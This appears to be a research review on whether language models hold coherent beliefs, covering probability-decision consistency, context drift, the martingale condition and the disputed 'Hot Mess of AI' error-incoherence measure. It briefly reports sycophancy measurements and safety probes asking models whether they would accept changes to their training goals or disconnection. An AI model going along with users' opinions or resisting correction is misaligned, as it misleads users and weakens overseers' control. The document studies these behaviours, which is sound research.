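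In all 16 combinations of model and task, Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions contained some information that their stated probabilities did not. Using the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the average squared error of predictions about who was ill by 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other models. The uncertainty intervals for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning included zero. Decisions mostly moved in the expected direction as stated probabilities rose. The one clear exception was Llama on the task about children with fever.

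When the researchers tested the same models on the law of total probability, no model was consistently best. A model whose decisions match its stated probabilities may therefore still have probabilities that conflict with one another.

The extra information in a decision could also come from noise. If each answer is an imperfect reading of one underlying belief, a second reading will improve predictions even when nothing is being left out. Starting from this idea, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs (three probability reports and 13 decisions) for each of 500 cases in three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average outcome.

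They assume that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the belief, lies behind all 16 outputs for a case. For a yes/no decision *j*, their model is

log-odds(the system chooses yes) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ × log-odds(*z*),

where *α*ⱼ and *β*ⱼ are fitted to the data and *β*ⱼ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They then inferred *z* from the probability reports and used it to predict the decisions, and did the same in reverse.

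For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Representing a belief with two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve them. In the best models, predictions from a single stated probability achieved more than 90% of the above-chance performance of predictions from all the other outputs combined.

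Predictable behaviour can still be contradictory, because the fitted equation has a separate threshold for each type of decision. A model could regularly refuse bets that are worth taking according to its stated probabilities and still fit the equation well. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the thresholds across three versions of the same choice. A bet that gains *r* points if an event happens and loses one point if it does not is worth taking when the probability exceeds 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* = 2, the threshold is the same as when a model is told to act above 33.3%, or to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

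Weaker models used different thresholds for these equivalent versions, and often needed a higher probability before accepting a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models with reported thresholds, came closest to the instructed values and showed almost no such framing effects. This is good evidence that more capable models make decisions more consistent with their stated beliefs. But each of the 16 outputs concerns a single event, so the study does not test whether credences in different events are consistent with each other.

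Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs can change as it reasons. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each line. Typically, about half the variation among answers to the same case depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. A model's decisions were also generally easier to predict from probabilities it reported after the same reasoning. Two conversations about the same patient can therefore lead to different beliefs, and averaging repeated answers within either conversation would not remove the difference.

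## Coherence within one conversation and across separate ones

If a language model works like a mixture of simulated speakers, its answers should be more consistent within one conversation than between two. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They gave 11 models a questionnaire about their intended behavior in a task, and then the task, either in the same conversation or in a fresh one. They repeated this about 54 times per model with different sampling settings and instructions, then correlated the questionnaire answers with the model's behavior in the task.

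| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Going along with other people's opinions (sycophancy) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Reporting and revising confidence (honesty) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the link between questionnaire answers and behaviour disappeared. The models' answers were fairly similar in the two set-ups, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. Having the questionnaire in context therefore seems to have changed how the models behaved. The honesty task is the closest of the four to a test of belief, and most of its correlation remained. For stereotypes, the correlations were negative in both set-ups, meaning that models gave more stereotyped answers when they had declared a stronger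 intention to avoid them.

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall across separate conversations. Qwen 235B has more than three times as many parameters as Llama, but its correlation fell from 0.72 within one conversation to −0.14 across separate ones, so greater size did not prevent the drop. A low correlation does not always mean that a model contradicts itself, because a model with one fixed disposition would vary only by chance, leaving no systematic variation to correlate.

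### The pull of an earlier answer

A model that repeats an earlier answer it can see might be copying it, or it might be treating that answer as a reason to believe the same thing again. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then answered again. In most versions, it also received advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see its first choice, and 13.1% when it could. Without advice, it never changed an answer it could see.

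Copying does not explain this. In a simpler task, when the researchers replaced the model's correct answer with a wrong one, the model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. The answer's stated source also mattered. When they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, it changed its mind about as often as when it saw no answer.

Seeing its own first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 0.21, even though the answer contained no information that Gemma lacked. The model became more consistent with the transcript, but it had no evidence for the change. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) describes a similar effect in longer tasks. It compares giving a model all the facts at once with giving it the same facts over several turns. When the facts arrive over several turns, the model may guess before it has them all, and its early guesses can pull the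 final answer away from what the full evidence supports.

A model can also imitate its earlier answers without reasoning about them. *CAPE* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5-turbo used its previous answers to a personality questionnaire as examples to follow. This made its answers more consistent but did not guarantee that they were logically compatible.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, used a version of twenty questions to test whether a model that answers consistently also holds a stable belief. The model silently chose one of ten numbers and answered yes/no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the dialogue and, in the copy, asked the model which number it had chosen. A judge model found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers in the main dialogues, but the number GPT-4o named in the copies changed in 43% of turns.

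Further training improved one kind of consistency with little or no effect on the other. Qwen-2.5-14B initially contradicted itself in every dialogue and changed its number in 37% of turns. Ordinary training on contradiction-free dialogues cut the share of dialogues with a contradiction to 14%, but the number still changed in 32% of turns. Training that instead penalized shifts in the model's probabilities for the ten numbers cut changes to 14% of turns, but every dialogue still contained a contradiction.

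A consistent transcript is therefore weak evidence of a stable belief. But the game is an extreme case, because the model has nowhere to record its choice, whereas the location of the Eiffel Tower is in its weights before the conversation starts.

### Opinions that shift as the context grows

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to the same question before and after a task. In the talking conditions, two models debated or one tried to persuade the other, for up to ten rounds, about moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. In the reading conditions, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did its own research online, and the questions came from political surveys.

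The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. Each cell below gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage of tool choices that changed. The persuasion figures are for arguments based on facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
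| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |

Some of these changes are probably sampling noise. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated political beliefs after research, so noise can explain little of the 13.5% it changed after reading. DeepSeek's 12.2% after reading is much weaker evidence of a real change, because it also changed 10.1% after research. Most models also changed their tool choices about equally often after reading and after research, as we would expect if most of those changes were noise. Debate and persuasion had much larger effects on GPT-5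 than any effect in the reading conditions, although they concerned different questions.

The stronger models did not hold their stated beliefs more steadily. GPT-5's beliefs changed most in debate and persuasion, and GPT-OSS-120B's changed least in both and in reading. Geng and colleagues attribute the small effect of reading on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek to a limited ability to learn from long contexts. If they are right, greater capability could widen the gap between what a model says in a fresh conversation and what it says at the end of a long one. But the pattern is not consistent. Claude's beliefs changed about as little in debate as GPT-OSS-120B's, and GPT-5's changed less than Grok's or Claude's after reading.

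It isn't clear what in the texts changed the models' answers. In a follow-up with selected texts and questions, Geng and colleagues masked the 200 sentences most relevant to each question, and Grok still changed its stated belief 90% of the time after reading conservative material. This suggests that a text's general slant was enough to change Grok's answers. But Grok also changed its answer 77% of the time when it read only the ten most relevant sentences, so a few relevant sentences may have nearly the same effect.

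Many changes caused by context are improvements. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers to the last message of a conversation with and without the earlier turns. An estimated 44.7% of answers differed materially. The answer with full context scored higher in 36% of cases, lower in 6%, and tied in the rest. A model that ignored what its user had said would be more stable but less useful, so a test of coherence has to distinguish responding to new information from changing without good reason.

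### The martingale condition

The martingale condition is one consistency check on how credences change over time. A coherent reasoner's credence today must equal the credence it expects to have after further evidence, which follows from the law of total probability.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a bridge opening on time. An inspection report is due tomorrow, and the model assigns equal probability to a good report and a bad one. If a good report would raise its probability for an on-time opening to 0.8, a bad one must lower it to 0.4, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If a bad report would lower it only to 0.5, the expected probability tomorrow is 0.65, so the model should assign 0.65 today. Otherwise a bettor could pay the model $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the bridge opens on time, then sell it back tomorrow for $65 on average.

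The condition allows large changes of mind but not predictable ones. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this to test models as they reasoned step by step without new outside evidence. A judge model estimated the credence expressed at each stage, and the researchers fitted the line

change in credence = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × earlier credence.

For a coherent reasoner, the slope *β*₁ should be zero. A slope of 0.1 means that a credence of 0.9 rises by 0.08 relative to a credence of 0.1, so the model tends to become more confident in what it already believed.

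The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 per step on forecasting questions and 0.103 on statements from an online forum where people invite others to challenge their views. Set-ups with steeper slopes also tended to produce worse forecasts. Random error in the judge's readings is unlikely to explain the positive slopes. Such error would normally push slopes below zero, because a reading that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one.

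In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the condition to a model that repeatedly answers the same multiple-choice question in one context. Its own answers add no information about the question, so its average probability for each option should stay the same. With Llama 3.1 8B, the averages shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The early drift largely disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers from separate runs.

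They also trained models to drift less. Their method generates several continuations and averages the model's predictions across them, separately for an early answer and a later one. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two averages, with the later one held fixed as the target. In effect, the model learns to start with the probabilities it would otherwise reach after several answers. Training on commonsense questions also reduced drift on two other benchmarks, for both Llama and OLMo 3 7B.

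A settled belief can still be inaccurate. Without the five added answers, untrained Llama was right on only 50% of the common-sense questions when judged by its settled probabilities, compared with 78% when it answered directly. The trained model matched the direct answers, at 77% to 78%. Training improved its calibration in some tests and worsened it in others, and Kim and colleagues note that satisfying the martingale condition does not guarantee good calibration.

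The condition also doesn't make separate conversations agree. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 1/2 for "yes", moves to 2/3 if it happens to write "yes" and to 1/3 if it writes "no", and keeps updating on its own answers in this way. Its expected probability after the first answer is still 1/2, and at every later step the expected next probability equals the current one, so the model satisfies the condition. But its first few random answers largely determine where it ends up, so one conversation could settle near 0.9 and another near 0.2.

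### Keeping a belief while reasoning

A model may also fail to keep a belief because it is bad at the task. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* by writing multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. They then tested whether a model kept its belief as its reasoning grew longer.

Increasing model size alone did not improve consistency, but further pretraining on code and mathematics did, which suggests that the kind of training matters more than size for keeping a belief within a conversation. However, the models with this extra training also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and superficial consistency do not necessarily go together, which fits Luo and colleagues' results from training Qwen.

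### Whose belief is it?

We can use these comparisons to decide where a belief belongs. If it appears in every fresh conversation, we can reasonably attribute it to the model. If it appears or disappears when the description of a character changes, it belongs to that persona. If it depends on what the model said or read earlier, it belongs to the conversation.

Common factual beliefs mostly seem to belong to the model rather than to the character it is playing. In role-play experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues, even a prompt that made Llama 3.3 70B adopt a character every time barely changed which statements its internal activity marked as true. Other stable tendencies may not match what a model says about itself. In a test of stereotypes by Kocielnik and colleagues, the models' behaviour was almost identical across conversations (a correlation of 0.98) but went against their stated intentions.

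Personas seem to have a shallower effect unless developers train them in deeply. They can make a model's self-reports more consistent without making its behaviour match. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave models 30 character descriptions, self-reports became steadier across conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But nine models had lacked a reliable link between self-report and behaviour across conversations, and none of them gained one.

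The opinions a model gives on moral and political questions often depend at least partly on the conversation. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 could answer the same question differently depending on what came before it, and that these differences were generally more common when the conversation stayed on one topic. One reason to run consistency checks in separate conversations is that a model with its first answer in context may adjust the second to match, hiding the contradiction the check is meant to find.

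## Repeated sampling and the dispute over larger models' errors

The simplest way to compare separate conversations is to ask the same question in each. A model with a settled view should give the same answer every time. Some researchers have argued that stronger models can be worse at this, contrary to what we might expect, and that inconsistency accounts for more of a model's failures as it becomes more capable. Their argument began with a conjecture about goals and behaviour, so it isn't obvious how far it applies to beliefs.

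### The hot mess conjecture

The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) conjectured in a blog post that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. A common worry about advanced AI is that a superintelligent system would pursue a slightly wrong goal so single-mindedly that it caused a disaster. This worry assumes that intelligence brings coherent behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this because people, who seem to be the smartest animals, keep changing their goals and sabotaging their own plans.

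Sohl-Dickstein tested the conjecture by surveying 14 people he knew, who all had a PhD or were working towards one. He did not tell them his hypothesis. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people, including the one who had listed the organisms, ranked the 60 entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

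Among living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models alike, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein also notes that clever behaviour can look aimless to someone who doesn't understand it, so a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but harder to follow.

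Survey respondents judged how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed goal, whether its goals are consistent with each other, and whether it undermines itself. Their answers are not evidence about beliefs. A company with hundreds of unrelated projects would fit a single goal poorly even if its managers never contradicted one another.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the co-authors. They split a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same from one sample to the next, and variance, the part that changes:

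error = bias² + variance.

Suppose we ask a model many times how likely the correct option is, and it answers 0.9 half the time and 0.3 the other half. Its average answer is 0.6, which is 0.4 below 1, so the squared bias is 0.16. Each answer is 0.3 away from the average, so the variance is 0.09. The squared bias and variance add up to the average squared error, (0.1² + 0.7²)/2 = 0.25.

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, in this case 0.09/0.25, or 36%. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers scatter around the truth but are right on average. Hägele and colleagues chose a share instead of an amount to separate the kind of errors a model makes from how many it makes. Their main results for multiple-choice questions use a version based on log loss, and they found the same patterns with squared error.

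The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all current in the summer of 2025. The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. Each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of worked examples placed before it. The variance therefore includes the effect of changing the examples as well as chance.

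The models made 30 attempts at each of 500 real software problems, and the researchers recorded which tests the code passed. The models also answered each safety question 30 times, including whether they would accept changes to their training goals. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time, but Hägele and colleagues picked this question because its variance was among the highest.

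### Longer reasoning

Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or, in coding, with the number of actions it took. This was the most consistent result, and it held for every task and model tested.

Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so the pattern could reflect difficulty alone. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared samples for the same GPQA question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the samples with longer reasoning had much higher error-incoherence.

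The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation for the correlation between longer reasoning and more varied answers. On many questions, a short argument might plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one could lead to any of them. The correlation would then be real but caused by the questions, whichever model was answering, so we could learn little about models from it.

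Developers can tell a model to reason for longer by setting a larger reasoning budget when they call it. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the increase that came with spontaneously longer reasoning. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chance to backtrack and correct mistakes, but they could not check this because the companies do not publish how their budgets work.

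Averaging samples had a more predictable effect. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias stayed the same. In the earlier example, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and leave the squared bias at 0.16, so error-incoherence would fall from 36% to 6%. Most of the error would remain, because averaging cannot remove a mistake that every sample shares.

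### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. In every group, both bias and variance fell as models grew. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias, so error-incoherence fell too. On the hardest questions, bias fell about as quickly as it did on the easy ones, but variance fell much more slowly, so error-incoherence rose.

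The same happened with Qwen3 on GPQA. Google's Gemma 3 models also showed a rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Across the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, on an artificial task. A program computed, step by step, the path of a point moving to the bottom of a long, narrow valley in four dimensions, and the models learned to predict the program's next step. The researchers then started each model at 4,096 different points and let it continue from its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

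Larger models finished closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that models learn the right target before they learn to reach it reliably. But in this task, unlike the others, the variance came from the different starting points, not from any model contradicting itself. The models always took the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so repeating a run from the same point would have given the same result.

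### A larger share of a smaller error

Hägele and colleagues took their results as evidence that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM objected to both the measure and this conclusion.

Because error-incoherence is a ratio, it can rise even as a model's answers become more consistent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.02 and 0.04. The larger model's answers vary less, and its total error is less than a sixth as large, but its error-incoherence is 67% instead of 25%. RobertM gives the extreme case of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which makes almost no errors but scores close to the maximum. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer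 scores 0, the best possible score.

Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but defended the ratio. He argued that companies already work hard to reduce errors of every kind, and that the open question is what the remaining errors will look like. That question is reasonable, but its answer does not show whether a model has become more or less consistent, which depends on how much its answers vary.

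The comparison of long and short reasoning on the same question largely avoids this problem. The two groups of answers were about equally accurate, so their total errors were probably similar. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the answers with longer reasoning, which meant that those answers varied more. The problem does affect the comparison between small and large models, because larger models make far fewer errors.

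RobertM objected that the small models failed at the artificial task because they lacked the ability to do it. They stopped following the program's path and got stuck, which produced a large bias and little variance. Nothing suggests that they had learned to aim at a different point. A commenter who defended the paper replied that bias still fell faster than variance, which is some evidence that models first learn what to aim at. Even if that is right, it concerns how a model learns to pursue a target, not whether its beliefs agree with one another.

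The two sides also disagreed about what the evidence on size showed overall. According to RobertM, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, for example, it fell on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein countered that error-incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the paper's three main comparisons. But those two were the survey of opinions and the artificial task. Only the third measured language models, and its results were mixed.

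Sohl-Dickstein also defended using these results to predict the errors of superintelligent systems. The total loss of small models has often predicted the loss of much larger ones, and he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments. But a ratio of two shrinking quantities is harder to extrapolate than a total. Error-incoherence eventually approaches 1 if variance keeps falling slightly more slowly than bias, and 0 if it keeps falling slightly faster. On the hardest questions, variance falls faster than bias in some of the paper's model families and more slowly in others, so the trend could go either way.

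### A narrower name

One of the paper's authors replied to RobertM that calling the measure "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. The author said a more precise name would be "cross-sample error-consistency", meaning the extent to which a model makes the same error each time. The author distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within one transcript agree with each other, neither of which the paper measured. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results implied about superintelligence.

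The team then revised both the paper and its accompanying blog post. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* originally claimed that models become more incoherent the longer they spend reasoning and acting, but it now makes that claim only about their failures. The team replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in most places, and the heading of the blog post's section on size now describes an "inconsistent relationship" with intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the original post, which he said the team had written much more hastily than the paper.

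The revision left some ambiguity. The new abstract still describes larger models as "more incoherent" than smaller ones in several settings and predicts industrial accidents. A reader who does not know the definition of "incoherent" used here could easily conclude that larger models contradict themselves more often.

### Eight right answers out of nine

Graham and colleagues re-analysed the raw data and found a more specific problem with the measure. When Hägele and colleagues compared models of different sizes, each answer was a single letter. The calculation assigns the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others almost 0 (10⁻¹²). It then takes the geometric mean of these probabilities (the *n*th root of the product of *n* values) to find the model's typical answer.

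Suppose a model chooses A eight times and B once. The geometric mean is about 0.05 for A and 0.00000000002 for B. Rescaling these values to add up to 1 puts almost all of the probability on A, so the calculation treats the model as certain of its most common answer. If A is right, the bias is almost zero, and almost all of the model's error comes from the one B answer.

Graham and colleagues invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original code. The disagreement column gives the share of answers that differ from the most common one.

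| Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Disagreement | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 11% | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 11% | 0.125 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 56% | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 67% | 0.940 |

The models in the top two rows disagree with themselves equally often, so a consistency check would give them the same result. But the one that is usually right has an error-incoherence score eight times as high, which is even higher than the score of a model that answers at random. Error-incoherence depends on which answer is correct, so correcting a mistake in the answer key could change a model's score even if its answers stayed the same.

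Using squared error would not solve the problem. The models in the top two rows would then have the same variance but still score 0.89 and 0.11, because the second makes eight times as many errors.

The same problem affects the score for a whole benchmark. Graham and colleagues show that this score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers.

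| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Questions it gets right nine times in ten | 60 | 40 |
| Questions it always gets right | 0 | 55 |
| Answers that differ from its usual answer | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 460 | 90 |
| Error-incoherence | 13% | 44% |

The larger model's answers to the same question disagree a third less often than the smaller model's, but its error-incoherence is more than three times as high. This is mainly because the smaller model repeats the same wrong answer on 35 questions where the larger model does not. Those questions add to the smaller model's errors without adding any disagreement, which keeps its error-incoherence low.

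Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the answers of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models:

- Answer entropy measures how widely the answers to a question are spread over the options.
- Self-disagreement is the chance that two answers to the same question differ.
- Flip rate is the share of answers that differ from the model's most common one.
- Lapse rate is how often a model gets a question wrong when it usually gets it right.

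The case for rising incoherence was strongest on the fifth of MMLU questions on which each family's largest model reasoned longest. On those questions, error-incoherence was higher in the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than in the smallest. But in every family, the other four measures were lower in the largest model than in the smallest. The same was true on GPQA, both for the full set and for its hardest fifth.

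This is strong evidence against the claim that larger models contradict themselves more often on repeated questions. Three of the four measures don't use the correct answers, so rising accuracy cannot distort them as it distorts the ratio. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports a similar result for reworded questions. Qwen3 models gave more consistent answers as their size increased from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though even the larger ones sometimes changed their answers.

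The re-analysis covers only three families of fairly small open models answering multiple-choice questions, and it compares model sizes, not lengths of reasoning. Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini for a probability for each option on these benchmarks, so the problem with single-letter answers does not arise in those tests.

Newer and larger models rarely contradict themselves when the question is clear and the answer matters. Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, on 175 questions of their own. All 20 of a model's answers to a question were compatible for 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. Narrowly fine-tuned models contradicted themselves much more often. But the researchers chose questions where a contradiction would be hard to excuse, such as whether to drive home after four beers, and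 developers train assistants to answer many such questions in a particular way. Graham and colleagues say that a good score on this test therefore does not prove that a model is coherent.

### What the dispute implies for beliefs

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between samples. It differs from epistemic coherence, which requires answers to related questions to agree. Suppose a model gives a true statement a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5 in each of 30 conversations. Its answers never vary, so its error-incoherence is 0, the best possible score, even though the two probabilities add up to 1.2. This persistent incoherence counts as bias.

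A model with perfectly coherent beliefs can also score as incoherent on this measure. A model that always gives one option a credence of 0.6 and the other 0.4 might choose between them in those proportions. If the first option is correct, the model's error-incoherence will be close to 1 over a large sample, because its most common answer is right. If the model instead states its credences as numbers, it gives the same numbers every time and scores 0.

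The results on model size therefore do not conflict with the evidence that more capable models tend to give more coherent credences. Potash, for example, subtracted the noise between samples, whereas Hägele and colleagues mostly measured that noise and the effect of changing the examples in the prompt.

The finding about the hardest questions may still matter for catching a model's mistakes. In the example of the two models, taking the most common answer to each question would correct 60 of the smaller model's 460 wrong answers, or 13%, and 40 of the larger model's 90, or 44%. If variance makes up a growing share of the errors on hard questions, repeating a question will expose a growing share of them. Repetition will never expose errors that a model makes the same way every time. Those errors can show up as contradictions only if they conflict with the model's answers to related questions.

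## Whether longer reasoning makes answers more consistent

Many current models can write out their working before they answer, which developers call reasoning or thinking. Users can usually turn it on or off or choose how much to allow. It improves accuracy on many hard problems, but it doesn't necessarily remove contradictions between separate conversations. The reasoning in one conversation has no access to the others, so two answers will agree only if each line of reasoning independently leads to the same conclusion.

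### How reasoning could help or hurt

Suppose we ask a model in one chat whether 391 is a prime number, and in another whether any number from 2 to 20 divides it. A model that answers without reasoning might contradict itself by saying yes both times. If it first works out in both chats that 17 × 23 = 391, its answers will agree because it derives them from the same fact. Reasoning can also help a model detect conflicts between a draft answer and other information it has learned.

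Checking can also remove slips. If a model gets a sum right 90% of the time and its slips are independent, it will get the sum right in both of two separate conversations 81% of the time. If it does the sum three times in each conversation and takes the majority answer, it will be right in both 94% of the time.

However, longer reasoning has more steps that can go wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of an uncorrected error, a 10-step argument has a 90% chance of containing none, but a 50-step argument has only a 61% chance. A model that lacks the answer may also reason its way into accepting a guess, and the guess may differ in another conversation.

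### Effort, length and difficulty

It is easy to confuse the effort a user permits, the length of the reasoning a model produces, and the difficulty of the question.

Setting a model's reasoning budget only roughly controls how much it reasons. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found a modest correlation between the budget requested and the amount of reasoning produced. Models may also keep reasoning when the feature is switched off. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out steps of inference in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions with its thinking mode disabled. Experiments that compare reasoning "on" with "off" may therefore be comparing a lot of reasoning with a little.

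Reasoning length also depends on how difficult the question is. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that models reasoned for longer about items on which people's judgments were more uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.50. If answers turn out to be less consistent after longer reasoning, the difficulty of the questions may be the reason.

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the same questions at different effort settings, or by collecting several answers to one question and ranking them by length. The ranking holds difficulty fixed but doesn't prove that length causes mistakes, since a stuck model will probably keep writing. The two methods can also give different results. In Hägele and colleagues' tests, error-incoherence rose when models spontaneously reasoned for longer, but usually fell slightly when they had larger reasoning budgets. In Potash's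 test of current assistants, reasoning length did not predict coherence.

### The same models with reasoning on and off

*Same Question, Different Answers* tested six Qwen3 models on reworded questions, with reasoning off and with it on. The researchers turned off random sampling, so any change came from the wording. They marked each answer to a factual question as correct, wrong or declined, and each answer to a maths problem as correct or wrong. They counted a mismatch when the mark for the original wording differed from the most common mark across the rewordings. The table gives the percentage of questions with a mismatch, first with reasoning off and then with it on.

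| Parameters | Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1 → 28.4 | 21.9 → 20.0 | 17.7 → 12.5 | 23.3 → 11.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8 → 13.7 | 23.1 → 17.7 | 11.4 → 7.2 | 11.9 → 1.6 |
| 4 billion | 20.3 → 18.8 | 19.0 → 10.9 | 5.7 → 3.8 | 7.3 → 3.0 |
| 8 billion | 16.3 → 20.2 | 15.7 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 2.8 | 8.4 → 2.2 |
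| 14 billion | 16.3 → 19.2 | 11.7 → 9.9 | 3.3 → 3.1 | 5.6 → 2.9 |
| 32 billion | 15.0 → 20.5 | 13.7 → 9.5 | 4.1 → 3.1 | 6.2 → 2.1 |

Reasoning reduced mismatches for every model on three of the four benchmarks. Accuracy usually rose too. The largest model's accuracy went from 65.2% to 81.8% on common misconceptions and from 92.5% to 100% on competition maths. However, the results with and without reasoning don't cover exactly the same questions. The largest model's results on misconceptions include 388 questions without reasoning and only 275 with it.

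Marking answers as correct or wrong hides some disagreement, because two different wrong numbers get the same mark. For the maths problems, the study also reports the chance that two wordings of the same problem produce different numbers. On competition maths, reasoning cut that chance from 31% to 10% for the smallest model and from 8% to 2% for the largest.

On obscure facts, mismatches rose with reasoning in four of the six models, including the three largest. But the largest model answered only about 4% of these questions correctly, with or without reasoning. We calculate from the study's figures that its increase came mostly from switching between a wrong answer and declining to answer, which rose from about 13 percentage points to 18. Mismatches involving a correct answer stayed at about 2 points.

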